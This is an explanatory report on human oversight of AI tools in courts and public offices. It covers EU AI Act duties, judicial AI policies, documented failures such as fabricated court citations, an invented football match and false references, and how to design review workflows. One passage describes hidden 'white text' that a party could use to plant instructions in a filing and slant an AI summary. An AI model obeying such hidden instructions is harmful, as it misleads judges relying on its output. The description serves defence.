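These examples are still provisional. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), another part of the same draft, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act required the Commission to provide the guidelines by 2 February 2026. Consultation on the draft was due to run until 23 July, and adoption was planned for the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026).

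### Oversight, training and dates under the EU Act

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate to the risk.

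The article mainly covers what the overseer can do and does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop may be enough for some systems. The Act sets a number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, not for tasks such as summarizing a witness statement. At least two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

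A lighter duty applies to AI of every risk level, including a tool that drafts minutes. Article 4 originally required organisations that provide or use AI to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Since the 2026 amendments, they need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, justifies the change on the grounds that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones. An EU court must still offer its clerks some form of support, but it does not have to show that they learned to find errors.

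The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they postponed the obligations for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then must meet these obligations only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them. The European Parliament and Council said that late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision had made compliance harder than expected.

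In December 2026, the literacy duty applies, but Article 14, on human oversight, does not yet apply. A court that buys a high-risk research tool today could use it unmodified for more than three and a half years before Article 14 applies to it. Data protection law and national rules apply in the meantime.

### What courts tell their own judges and staff

Because of judicial independence, judges largely write their own rules, which are shorter than the agency rules. They differ mainly in who chooses the AI tools.

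In England and Wales, a central steering group oversees the judiciary's adoption of AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, guides senior judges as they work with the court service and the Ministry of Justice on training, pilots and governance. It describes the approach as "cautious but positive". AI may support judicial decisions but not replace them. Judges may use only approved tools, must review the output and remain accountable for it.

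The October 2025 guidance for individual judges is still current alongside the statement. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the announcement of that guidance, reminds judges to keep private information out of public AI tools and tells them where to report accidental disclosures. Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated* highlights a new warning about "white text", which is text hidden in a document, for instance in white letters on a white page, that software can read but a person cannot see. A party could use it to give hidden instructions to the tool that summarises a filing. A judge who compared the summary with the printed page might notice that the summary was slanted but not know why.

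The US federal judiciary leaves more to individual courts. Its interim guidance went to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025. The contents became public that October, when the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described them in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which had asked about two judges' faulty orders. The guidance recommends that users review and independently verify all AI-generated content. It cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions. People who use AI and those who approve its use are accountable for the work.

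The Administrative Office's guidance consists of suggestions, which the office called temporary guideposts. It encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools. A task force of judges, court executives, technology staff and chambers staff wrote the guidance and is responsible for recommending permanent policies. At the time of the letter, the task force was also considering a website where courts could share their local rules. A clerk who moves from one federal court to another may find that the new court forbids using these tools for a task the old one allowed.

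California requires each of its state courts to have a policy on generative AI unless the court bans the technology. The state's Judicial Council adopted this requirement, Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, in July 2025 and gave courts until 15 December 2025 to comply. The policy must keep confidential information out of public tools and require users to take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct errors. It must also require a label on any work for the public that consists entirely of AI output. Courts can adopt or adapt the wording of a model policy.

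The California rule covers all use of generative AI by court staff, but it covers judges only for work outside deciding cases. A separate advisory standard covers judges' use of AI in their decisions. A research attorney who summarises a brief with AI must therefore follow a binding policy, while a judge who does the same to decide a case has only a recommendation to consider. This split respects judicial independence, but it places the firmer duty on staff, whose work someone else is more likely to check.

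New York's court system issued an interim AI policy for judges and staff in October 2025. It limits them to approved products and requires training. It also bars them from putting court filings, even public ones, into any tool that does not run on a private model under the court system's control. Most policies apply this restriction only to confidential material.

### One task under different rules

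Suppose someone deciding a case asks an AI tool to summarise what the parties or an applicant submitted. The table shows how each set of rules would probably treat the summary.

| Rules | Does the summary trigger stricter duties? | What must the person do? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Yes, if it is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Provide oversight suitable for the use; the agency must also test, train and offer appeals |
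| Canadian federal departments | Yes, and the duties grow with the impact of the decision | Make the final decision at the two upper levels |
| UK government | There is no formal trigger | Validate the decision if it is high-risk |
| EU AI Act | Probably, if the tool picks out key arguments or legal points for a judge; probably not, if it only lists events | Nothing specific yet; later, be able to interpret, override and stop the system |
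| Courts of England and Wales | No separate category | Use an approved tool, review the output and answer for it |
| US federal courts | No separate category | Review and independently verify all of it |
| California courts | No separate category | Take reasonable steps to verify and correct it, as a duty for staff and a recommendation for judges deciding cases |
| New York courts | No separate category, but only some tools may receive filings | Use an approved private tool and check the output |

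The US federal courts suggest the most checking but do not require it. The EU imposes the most detailed and enforceable duties, but they take effect late, and a vendor could avoid many of them by selling a tool that produces chronologies.

New York limits which AI tools court clerks may use, regardless of how they review the output. A clerk there may not paste even a public brief into a public chatbot, even if they plan to check the result carefully. A federal clerk has to look up the local policy.

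The order changes when the task is to summarise a published judgment for the court's website. The EU draft excludes this task from the court entry. If an American agency summarised one of its own published decisions for the public, that use would not normally count as high-impact, because nobody's claim depends on the summary. Under the court policies, a person should still check the summary. Courts are therefore stricter than agencies about low-risk work, at least in what they ask of the individual user.

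### How thorough a review must be

Most of these rules require a review without defining one. M-25-21 calls for "suitable" oversight, the EU Act for oversight that is appropriate and proportionate, and California for reasonable steps. The US federal courts' word "independently" is stronger because it implies checking a source other than the AI, but the Administrative Office's letter does not specify how far back through the sources a user should check.

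The Commission's draft comes closest to defining human review in its account of tools that compare a completed decision with past ones. A "proper" human review of such a tool's findings must be "meaningful and comprehensive", and the reviewer must consider the elements behind the original decision as well as the tool's result, so a glance at the screen would not be enough. But this definition applies only to one condition of one exemption, and it does not cover a clerk who checks minutes or a judge who reads a summary.

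None of the agency rules sets a minimum review time, a share of the source that the reviewer must read, or an acceptable rate of missed errors. M-25-21 requires agencies to assess the people who operate high-impact tools. They could do this by planting mistakes in a sample and counting how many their staff find, or by giving staff a short quiz on how the tool works. The memorandum also requires an official's signature, which records only that the official accepted the risk of the whole project.

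The law has good reason to leave some details of review open. Checking a date in an agenda takes seconds and checking a case summary may take hours, so one fixed standard would be wrong for nearly every task. But this flexibility lets an office call a quick look a review, and an auditor would struggle to show that it had broken the rule. A local policy can be more exact by stating, for each task, which source the reviewer must compare with the output and which errors to look for. For minutes, it could require the reviewer to compare them with the recording and check every recorded vote.

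## What goes wrong in routine AI tasks?

AI tools make different errors in different office tasks, and some are much easier to catch than others. Anyone can look up an invented court case, but nothing in a summary shows that a fact is missing. In several well-documented official failures of 2025, people either did not check the AI output or checked it and missed the error. Some had used the tool without permission.

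### Typical errors by task

The table lists a typical error for each common starter task and what someone who sees only the finished text could notice.

| Task | Typical error | What a reader of the output alone could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Leaves out a fact, or drops a qualification such as "alleged" | Usually nothing |
| Transcribing | Mishears a word or name, or gives a remark to the wrong speaker | Gibberish, but not a plausible wrong word |
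| Translating | Loses a negative, a degree of doubt or the exact meaning of a legal term | Clumsy wording, but not a fluent mistranslation |
| Redacting | Misses a name, or leaves details that identify someone | The missed name, if the reader goes through every page |
| Extracting data | Puts the wrong date or amount in a field | An impossible value, but not a plausible one |
| Desk research | Invents a source, or misstates a real one | Nothing, until the reader looks up the source |
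| Answering public enquiries | Gives an answer that is out of date or applies to a different kind of case | Usually nothing, because the person asking does not know the answer |

Translation is hard to check because the reviewer must know both languages. Suppose "you may appeal within 14 days" in an English notice to a tenant is translated as "you must appeal within 14 days". Neither the tenant nor the clerk who sent the notice is likely to notice the error, because the translated sentence is clear and the clerk cannot read it. The office may learn of the mistake only when the tenant files an appeal in the belief that it is required.

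Redaction differs from the other tasks because anything the tool misses, such as a witness's name, stays visible in the output for the reviewer to find. But one miss in 300 pages can expose the witness, and the office cannot undo the disclosure after releasing the file. A phrase such as "the only woman on the night shift" can also identify somebody without naming them.

Each value that AI extracts from a form is quick to check, but there are many of them. An office that takes ten values from each of 200 forms has 2,000 to check, and an error rate of 1% would leave 20 of them wrong. Ordinary software can reject a hearing date in 2062, but it will accept the date of the letter entered as the date of the hearing.

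A chatbot's answer to a public enquiry normally reaches the person before staff see it. Someone who is told that the deadline is 28 days when it is 14 has no reason to complain until the office rejects their late application.

### Measured errors in notes of conversations

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and write the doctor's note. Staff from Ontario Health and the provincial health ministry tested 20 of them, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank. The province had already approved all 20 for healthcare providers to buy.

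The testers used two simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. Nine products invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details, according to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. Every product had a problem with at least one conversation. Some added blood tests or a therapy referral that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, as Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reported.

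These figures count products, not notes with errors. If each of the 20 products wrote one note for each of the two conversations, there were 40 notes. Nine products made things up in at least one note, so between 9 and 18 notes, or 23% to 45%, would contain invented information. The same calculation gives 30% to 60% for incorrect information and 43% to 85% for missing details. Two conversations make a very small test, but even the lowest of these figures is too high for an office that plans to send out notes without reading them.

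The figures for omissions conflict. The C.D. Howe Institute reports omissions or incomplete documentation in 30% of the products, which would be six, not 17. Omissions were the most common fault if the count is 17 and the least common if it is six. The two counts may use different definitions. The institute also notes that the results apply to tools in use through summer 2025 and that these products change quickly.

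A committee secretary cannot assume that these percentages apply to ordinary meetings, because medical consultations include drug names and doses that ordinary meetings do not. But the tools do much the same job in both settings, and the province's approval of a product did not guarantee accurate notes.

Notes that people write themselves also have gaps. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI scribe to four social workers in South Korea who visit older people at home. Over two weeks, the social workers reported that the scribe brought up information they had missed during their interviews. A fair test of AI minutes therefore compares them with the minutes a busy secretary would otherwise have written.

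Comparable rates for the other tasks are hard to find, partly because few offices publish evaluations. A court that wants to know how often a tool misses a name in its own files will probably have to count the misses itself.

### Why omissions are harder to catch than inventions

A reviewer can find inventions by checking each statement in the AI's output against the source, but has to read the source itself to find omissions. If a two-page summary of a 300-page case file contains 40 statements with page references, a clerk can check for inventions by looking up the 40 references. To find omissions, the clerk has to read all 300 pages and judge whether each thing left out mattered.

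An unfamiliar name or a quotation that sounds too convenient can also make a reviewer suspect that the AI invented something, but a summary that omits the second medical report reads as smoothly as one that includes it.

An AI summary can leave out a qualification. Suppose a tenant disputes a repair, and the file contains the sentence "The landlord says that he repaired the boiler in March." If the summary says "The landlord repaired the boiler in March," it presents one side's claim as fact. A clerk who follows the page reference will find the landlord, the boiler and the month, and may well approve the sentence.

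The same difference affects which mistakes become public. A lawyer or academic who knows the subject can recognise a false quotation in a published document, but an outsider who has never seen the source cannot tell what the document left out. The public record of AI failures therefore probably overrepresents inventions relative to omissions. The Ontario testers could count omissions because they knew what the simulated doctor and patient had said.

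### Two federal court orders

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that staff had prepared with AI. Both judges described what happened in letters that the judiciary passed to the Senate that October.

A law school intern working for Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey used ChatGPT for legal research on an opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix, and told nobody, Neals (2025) wrote. Neals had already banned generative AI from research and drafting, but had told staff only verbally. An early draft of the opinion then went onto the docket, the court's public record of the case, on 30 June.

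Three weeks later, on 22 July, the company's lawyers wrote to the court about the errors. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that were not in the cited sources, including one that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them and said other judges had denied motions to dismiss that they had granted, according to a letter to Neals from Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee (Grassley 2025). Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July and issued a new one on 19 August.

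By then, plaintiffs in another case, against Outlook Therapeutics, had cited the flawed opinion to support their own arguments, according to *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* in Today's General Counsel.

Neals wrote that every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. A citation check could have caught the false quotations from other cases, but a reviewer would have had to compare the statements attributed to CorMedix with the documents in its own case.

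The other order came from Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi, who on 20 July temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to pull together public information from the docket. The clerk used this, a kind of case-file summary, as a foundation for a binding order.

The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted state law and made factual statements the record did not support. It also referred to four people who do not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The state's lawyers pointed out the problems, and the court replaced the order on 23 July. Wingate at first called the mistakes "clerical". He later explained that he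 meant a failure to confirm facts, not an error in legal reasoning.

Both judges described what went onto the docket as "an early draft that had not gone through the standard review process". Neither explained how the draft got there or said whether he had read it. Their letters therefore show that the review did not happen, but they are weak evidence that it would have caught the errors.

Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff also print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases would catch few of the errors in his order, because most of them concerned people and facts in the docket. The second clerk could catch those, but only by checking the draft against the docket.

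The Administrative Office of the United States Courts issued its interim guidance after both orders, but Neals's intern had already broken a rule stricter than anything in the guidance.

### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police, in England, used false information from Microsoft Copilot when assessing the risk of a football match. The Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, a safety panel convened by the city council decided that Maccabi's fans could not attend.

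Material from AI searches reached the panel in two documents. A senior officer wrote the first, a letter of 10 October, after the panel's chair asked for a clearer reason to exclude the fans. The letter described disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024. Some of its questionable claims came from an AI search, according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the Home Affairs Committee of MPs.

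After public criticism of the ban, the panel arranged to reconsider the matter on 24 October and asked the police for a written report. The police wrote that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, recorded in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that one interviewee told inspectors the claim came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

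The invented match appeared a week after the panel decided on the ban, so although it is often treated as a cause, it could at most have influenced the panel's second look. The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), says the report of 24 October "underpinned the decision", but this does not fit the dates given by the MPs and Cooke. The letter of 10 October came before the ban, but Cooke found that the police did not repeat its inaccuracies when they briefed the panel on 16 October. It is therefore unclear how much AI contributed to the result.

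The force's dedicated intelligence structure should have validated the material, but some of the report's contents never passed through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The panel also had a chance to question the evidence, but the MPs concluded that it did not challenge the police enough. Checking West Ham's past fixtures would have settled the matter in a minute.

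The force also had trouble tracing the source of its mistake. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the MPs on 1 December that the match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in writing six days later. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not known about Copilot when he gave evidence, although others in the force did by January. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), the committee's chair told the House of Commons in February that the force was still considering whether to use AI and had not authorised it.

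AI did not cause all the problems in the police report. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies, and people may have made several of them without AI. For example, the police wrote that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but the Dutch police gave the inspectors a figure of 1,200. Guildford called the larger number a "professional assumption". The report also contained sensitive intelligence that the force should have redacted, and somebody leaked it to the media.

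Cooke blamed confirmation bias, saying the force expected trouble from the Maccabi fans and gave too much weight to claims that supported this view. A reviewer with this bias has little reason to question an AI answer that fits their expectations. This differs from automation bias because the reviewer trusts the claim for its content and might have accepted it from a newspaper too.

The watchdog is investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings, but it has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. The force has since banned the use of AI in similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate's final report, published in September 2026, recommends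 robust quality checks on any intelligence prepared with AI.

### False references in a government report

The Australian case began with formatting, a task most offices would call low-risk. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The department agreed to let Deloitte use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the system's code.

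Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance that the consultants also used generative AI for two publishing tasks near the end of the project. They used it to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the report's citations to match a style guide.

The finished report of July 2025 cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five pages. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that does not appear to exist, and gave a real article by Terry Carney a false title. These details come from a journalist's enquiry that a deputy secretary at the employment department forwarded to Deloitte on 22 August (Rishniw, 2025). The case summary also contained errors, and Fortune (2025) reported that a quotation from a federal court judgment was fabricated.

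Formatting a reference should not change a book's title. A likely cause is the word "complete", which tends to make a language model fill any gap in a draft reference. The consultants gave the tool a full list of sources, but this evidently did not prevent the error.

Unlike the draft court orders, this text was reviewed by Deloitte staff, who corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte wrote that its team had training in responsible AI use, including the importance of checking all outputs against source materials, but it did not describe how they carried out the review. To catch a false reference, a reviewer has to search for the book, because the AI has formatted the reference perfectly and a check of commas and italics will pass it.

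The errors also raised a question about disclosure. Deloitte said it had told the department what caused them. Rishniw disputed this, writing that nobody had told the department that AI was responsible. She also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI use. If a department does not know how a contractor used AI, it cannot focus its own checks on the riskiest parts of the work.

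Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September, after a further review under its chief risk officer, and maintained that the findings and recommendations had not changed. The firm refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The department described the changes only as "identified corrections", so they may have nothing to do with AI.

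### AI notes in social work

Many British local authorities have approved AI transcription tools for social work. The tools record a conversation with a client and produce a transcript or a draft case note. CARE (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use them, citing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. The institute's researchers conducted 39 interviews across 17 councils, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

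Social workers welcomed the time they saved, but the researchers also heard of "gibberish" and of notes that falsely recorded suicidal thoughts. Gibberish is embarrassing but easy to spot, while a false record of suicidal thoughts looks like any other important entry, and a colleague who opens the file a year later may act on it. The colleague cannot safely delete or ignore it either, because it might be true.

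The tools are designed to require a social worker's sign-off before anything moves forward, but the sign-off is the same however carefully a note was checked. CASCAIDr (2026) reports that some staff spend an hour checking a note, while others, under severe time pressure, skim it in minutes and paste it into the case system.

Some of this variation comes from unclear instructions, since the researchers found differing views on how much checking the notes need. Social workers still bear much of the risk. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that they could face professional or legal consequences for errors in AI notes. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, accepts that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with clients, but calls for regulation, testing and guidance as well as proper review.

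Interviews can show that these errors occur, but not how often. Councils would need to compare a sample of approved notes with the recordings to find out how many contain a missed error.

### Which checks failed

The cases differ in whether anyone had approved the use of AI and in what happened to the output afterwards.

| Case | Had anyone approved this use of AI? | Did a person check the output before use? |
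|---|---|---|
| CorMedix opinion | No, the judge's policy banned it | No |
| Mississippi order | Unclear, as Wingate mentions no earlier policy | No |
| Police report | No | Partly, as some material bypassed the usual validation |
| Deloitte report | The department had agreed to AI only for analysing code | Yes, but the review missed errors |
| Social work notes | Yes, where the council supplied the tool | Sometimes carefully, sometimes barely |

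Unapproved AI use tends to be poorly checked. An intern who hides using ChatGPT cannot ask a law clerk to check the quotations with extra care, and the clerk has no reason to suspect that they came from a chatbot. The same thing can happen in a large agency. Ontario public servants visited 400 AI websites between April and August 2025, and a Microsoft security tool rated 244 of them unsafe, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). The ministry responsible had not blocked many of these sites. Managers who see only the finished documents would not know which ones to check.

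Approval solves only part of the problem. Deloitte's staff had training, company guidelines and an in-house AI platform, and they still missed false references. Many social workers have an approved tool but too little time to check its notes. An office could prevent a repeat of the two court orders by requiring sign-off before a draft can be posted, but a reviewer could still sign after a quick skim.

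A stricter review step also has to be designed to catch the specific kind of error. Checking citations finds invented cases but not invented parties, which the reviewer needs to check against the docket. A reviewer who only reads a note to see whether it makes sense will notice gibberish, but needs to go back to the recording to find a false warning of suicide.

Outsiders exposed the errors in the court orders and the Deloitte report. The lawyers in the two court cases knew the record and had a client to protect, and Crawford could confirm which books she had written. In the police case, journalists and MPs questioned the evidence after the decision had become a national controversy. Most office documents have no readers like these. A false sentence in a client's case notes may go unread for months, and the next person to open the file may never have met the client.

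## How is human review built into a workflow?

An office builds human review into a workflow by naming a reviewer, giving that person the source material, and setting the software so that nothing goes out without their approval. It also has to decide in advance when to check less, check more, or go back to doing the work by hand. This takes staff time, and for some tasks the checking takes more time than the AI saves.

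### One set of minutes, from recording to archive

Suppose a court's rules committee meets in public for two hours each month, and an AI tool drafts the minutes from the recording. The table shows how one set of minutes moves through a workflow with a human in the loop.

| Step | What happens | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted input | The secretary confirms that the meeting was public and uploads the recording to a tool the court has approved | Confidential material leaving the court |
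| Linked output | The tool gives the time in the recording for each vote, decision and action item | Statements with no basis in the recording |
| Named reviewer | The secretary, who was at the meeting, reviews the draft; a named deputy covers absences | A draft that everyone assumes someone else has read |
| Checklist | The secretary compares names, dates, votes and action items with the recording, then goes through the agenda | Wrong details and missing decisions |
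| Correction | The secretary fixes the draft and rereads each changed passage | New mistakes that creep in during editing |
| Sign-off | The secretary approves one saved version, and the software releases only that version | An early or uncorrected draft going out |
| Log | The secretary records every review, including those that found nothing | Faults that keep coming back |
| Escalation | The secretary sends doubtful points to the chair and repeated faults to the person who manages the tool | Guesses, and faults that also affect other committees |
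| Manual fallback | The secretary writes the minutes from handwritten notes | Outages, and drafts too poor to correct |

Much of the official advice on these steps comes from documents about automated decisions on people, such as the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) and *Human review*, a page from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. An office that drafts public minutes can use a simpler version of these steps, for instance by keeping the log in a spreadsheet.

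Links to sources make the review faster. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts recommends that legal AI tools include them so that people can verify the output. If the draft links to minute 47 of the recording, the secretary can confirm a vote in seconds.

But a link can only lead to something the draft mentions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. That is close to true for legal research, where nobody has a list of the cases that a good answer should contain. Omissions are easier to find in minutes because the agenda lists the items they should cover. If item six has no outcome in the draft, the secretary knows which part of the recording to play. The agenda won't list a decision that the committee made under "any other business", so the secretary still needs some notes.

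Software can do part of the checklist, but a person has to review its results. Judges Neals and Wingate, whose chambers issued the two faulty orders in 2025, both use citation checkers that contain AI and have law clerks verify the results.

In their cases, early drafts went onto the docket, which is another reason sign-off should apply to one saved version. Software that releases only the approved file would prevent that mix-up, but a signature on a separate cover sheet would not.

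The ICO asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, and why. To let organisations work out an error rate, the log also has to include reviews that found no errors, since three errors in ten sets of minutes would be alarming but three in a thousand might not be.

Escalation, like review, needs named people who are responsible for it. Runyon's *New guide* quotes Aaron Judy, who heads innovation for Maricopa County, Arizona, warning that courts face legal and reputational risk if they don't clarify who is responsible when a system makes a mistake. The EDPS also wants a documented way to settle disagreements between two reviewers, or between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence in its answer.

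An office can easily lose its manual fallback, even if its policy requires one. A secretary who stops taking notes because the tool records everything has nothing to fall back on when the recording fails. The ICO suggests agreeing how long to use the alternative while developers fix the fault. Taking minutes by hand for a month would not be hard, but an office that has used AI to sort 500 letters a day for two years may no longer have the staff to do it manually.

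### Design choices and their costs

Review before use can stop errors, but it makes people wait. If a tool drafts 60 letters a day and a clerk can review 40, the backlog grows by 20 letters a day. According to *Automated decision making*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the ICO's draft guidance counts human involvement as meaningful only if the person reviews the decision while they can still change it. Review after use avoids the queue and suits outputs that the office can easily recall or replace, such as an internal dashboard, but it is a poor choice for a letter that tells someone to leave their home.

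A second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed. If each misses 30% of the errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 9% will get past both. But the misses are probably related, because both people may compare the draft with the same faulty transcript, or one may relax because a colleague has already looked. It helps to give them different sources, such as the recording for one and the committee's papers for the other. The EDPS reserves independent double review for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people, such as disciplinary proceedings. For minutes, doubling the review time would be hard to justify.

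Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they open the AI's version. After a meeting, the secretary might spend three minutes listing the decisions from memory, then compare the list with the draft minutes. A benefit claim would take longer because the caseworker would have to read the whole file to form a view, and most of the time saved by using the AI would be lost. An office could ask for this on one claim in twenty. The EDPS recommends periodically testing how staff decide without the system, which also keeps them able to do the work by hand.

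A log records the errors that reviewers found but not the ones they missed. To estimate how many they miss, a manager can plant known errors, for example by changing a date in some drafts, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 14 out of 20, the estimated share missed is 30%, but with so few planted errors the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the test underestimates the share missed. The manager must list the planted errors and remove them all before anything goes out. The EDPS accepts such tests only where they do not affect the public or disrupt the reviewers' work.

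Testing people in this way takes more work than confirming that a procedure exists. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the same trade-off for anyone enforcing the EU's oversight rules. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while testing human oversight in many settings takes a lot of resources. A small office could plant a few errors each quarter and add up the results over a year or two.

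Reviewers who have too much to read will skim. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight work, and breaks after high-stakes or distressing decisions. The ICO asks for a "manageable caseload". Neither gives a number, but an office can work one out by timing careful reviews. If a letter takes six minutes and reviewers need short pauses, eight an hour is realistic. At that pace, 200 letters a day take 25 hours, or about four people working six hours each. Two people could finish them in six hours only by spending less than four minutes on each letter.

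None of these checks works if the reviewer cannot reject the output. The EDPS wants job descriptions to state that staff may override the system, and wants staff to be able to halt it without reprisal if they suspect a wider fault. This occasionally causes needless delay when someone stops a tool that was working properly. An override rate near zero is hard for managers to interpret, because it could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is reading the output. Planted errors help managers tell which is true.

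### When full review can give way to spot checks

The National Center for State Courts, in its 2024 guide, tells reviewers to presume that AI output "will contain errors and likely bias", and to check all of it for accuracy, bias and completeness. A reviewer who does this treats an unfamiliar date as wrong until they find it in the source.

Reviewers' beliefs about a tool's reliability can affect how carefully they check its work. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, had one AI model check financial briefs that contained planted errors. When the instructions put the error rate at 3% instead of the true 30%, the model checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, it missed none. Lijo cautions that the experiment is not direct evidence about people, but a clerk who hears that a tool is nearly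 perfect has the same reason to check less.

Under the 2024 guide, a court that has become more comfortable with the technology can reconsider whether periodic spot checks would be enough. The answer depends on the task and on how reliable the tool has been. The National Center for State Courts adds that the approach may differ between a closed tool that a reputable vendor built for a specific purpose and a free public tool.

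The guide does not specify how many clean documents a court needs first, or what error rate it should accept. Once a court chooses an acceptable rate, it can calculate the number of documents. If 1% of documents had errors, the chance of finding none in 300 randomly chosen documents would be about 5% (0.99^300). A court that checks 300 randomly chosen documents and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

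In general, finding no errors in n items suggests that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 operations. Sixty items without an error support a claim that the rate is under 5%, while a claim of under 0.1% requires 3,000. If the court finds one error among its 300 items, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

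The rule holds only if items with no recorded error really have none. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If a court's reviewers caught a third, 300 items with no recorded error would support only the claim that the error rate is under 3%, because the reviewers would miss two errors for every one they found. A court should therefore estimate its reviewers' miss rate before it relies on a clean record.

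Infrequent tasks also take a long time to satisfy the rule. A committee that meets monthly would need 25 years to produce 300 sets of minutes. Twenty-five similar committees using the same tool could do it in one year. Counting each sentence as a separate item would be quicker but misleading, because one bad recording can spoil fifty sentences.

As for what error rate to accept, Lijo derives a threshold from the time that errors cost. In this model, skipping review makes sense when the error rate is below

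time needed to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing it during review).

If it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 minutes to fix it, and 600 minutes to sort out the consequences of missing it, the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. An office would need 352 clean drafts to show that its tool's error rate was below that. If sorting out a missed error took only 60 minutes, the threshold would be 10%, and about 30 clean drafts would be enough. An office can therefore reduce checks on agendas sooner than on letters with appeal deadlines. But the formula counts only minutes, so an office should not use it to decide whether to stop checking outputs that affect someone's rights.

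*From Process to Evidence* makes a more basic objection to using statistics here. It describes each generated document as a particular piece of writing, not a sample from a larger set, so a judgment about one does not carry over to the next. This is convincing for one-off legal drafts, since three hundred sound memos on unpaid rent are little evidence that a memo on a new point of constitutional law is sound. The objection is weaker for hearing reminders, because the letters all have the same form and the office wants to know the error rate across the next thousand, although that rate doesn't identify which letters are wrong.

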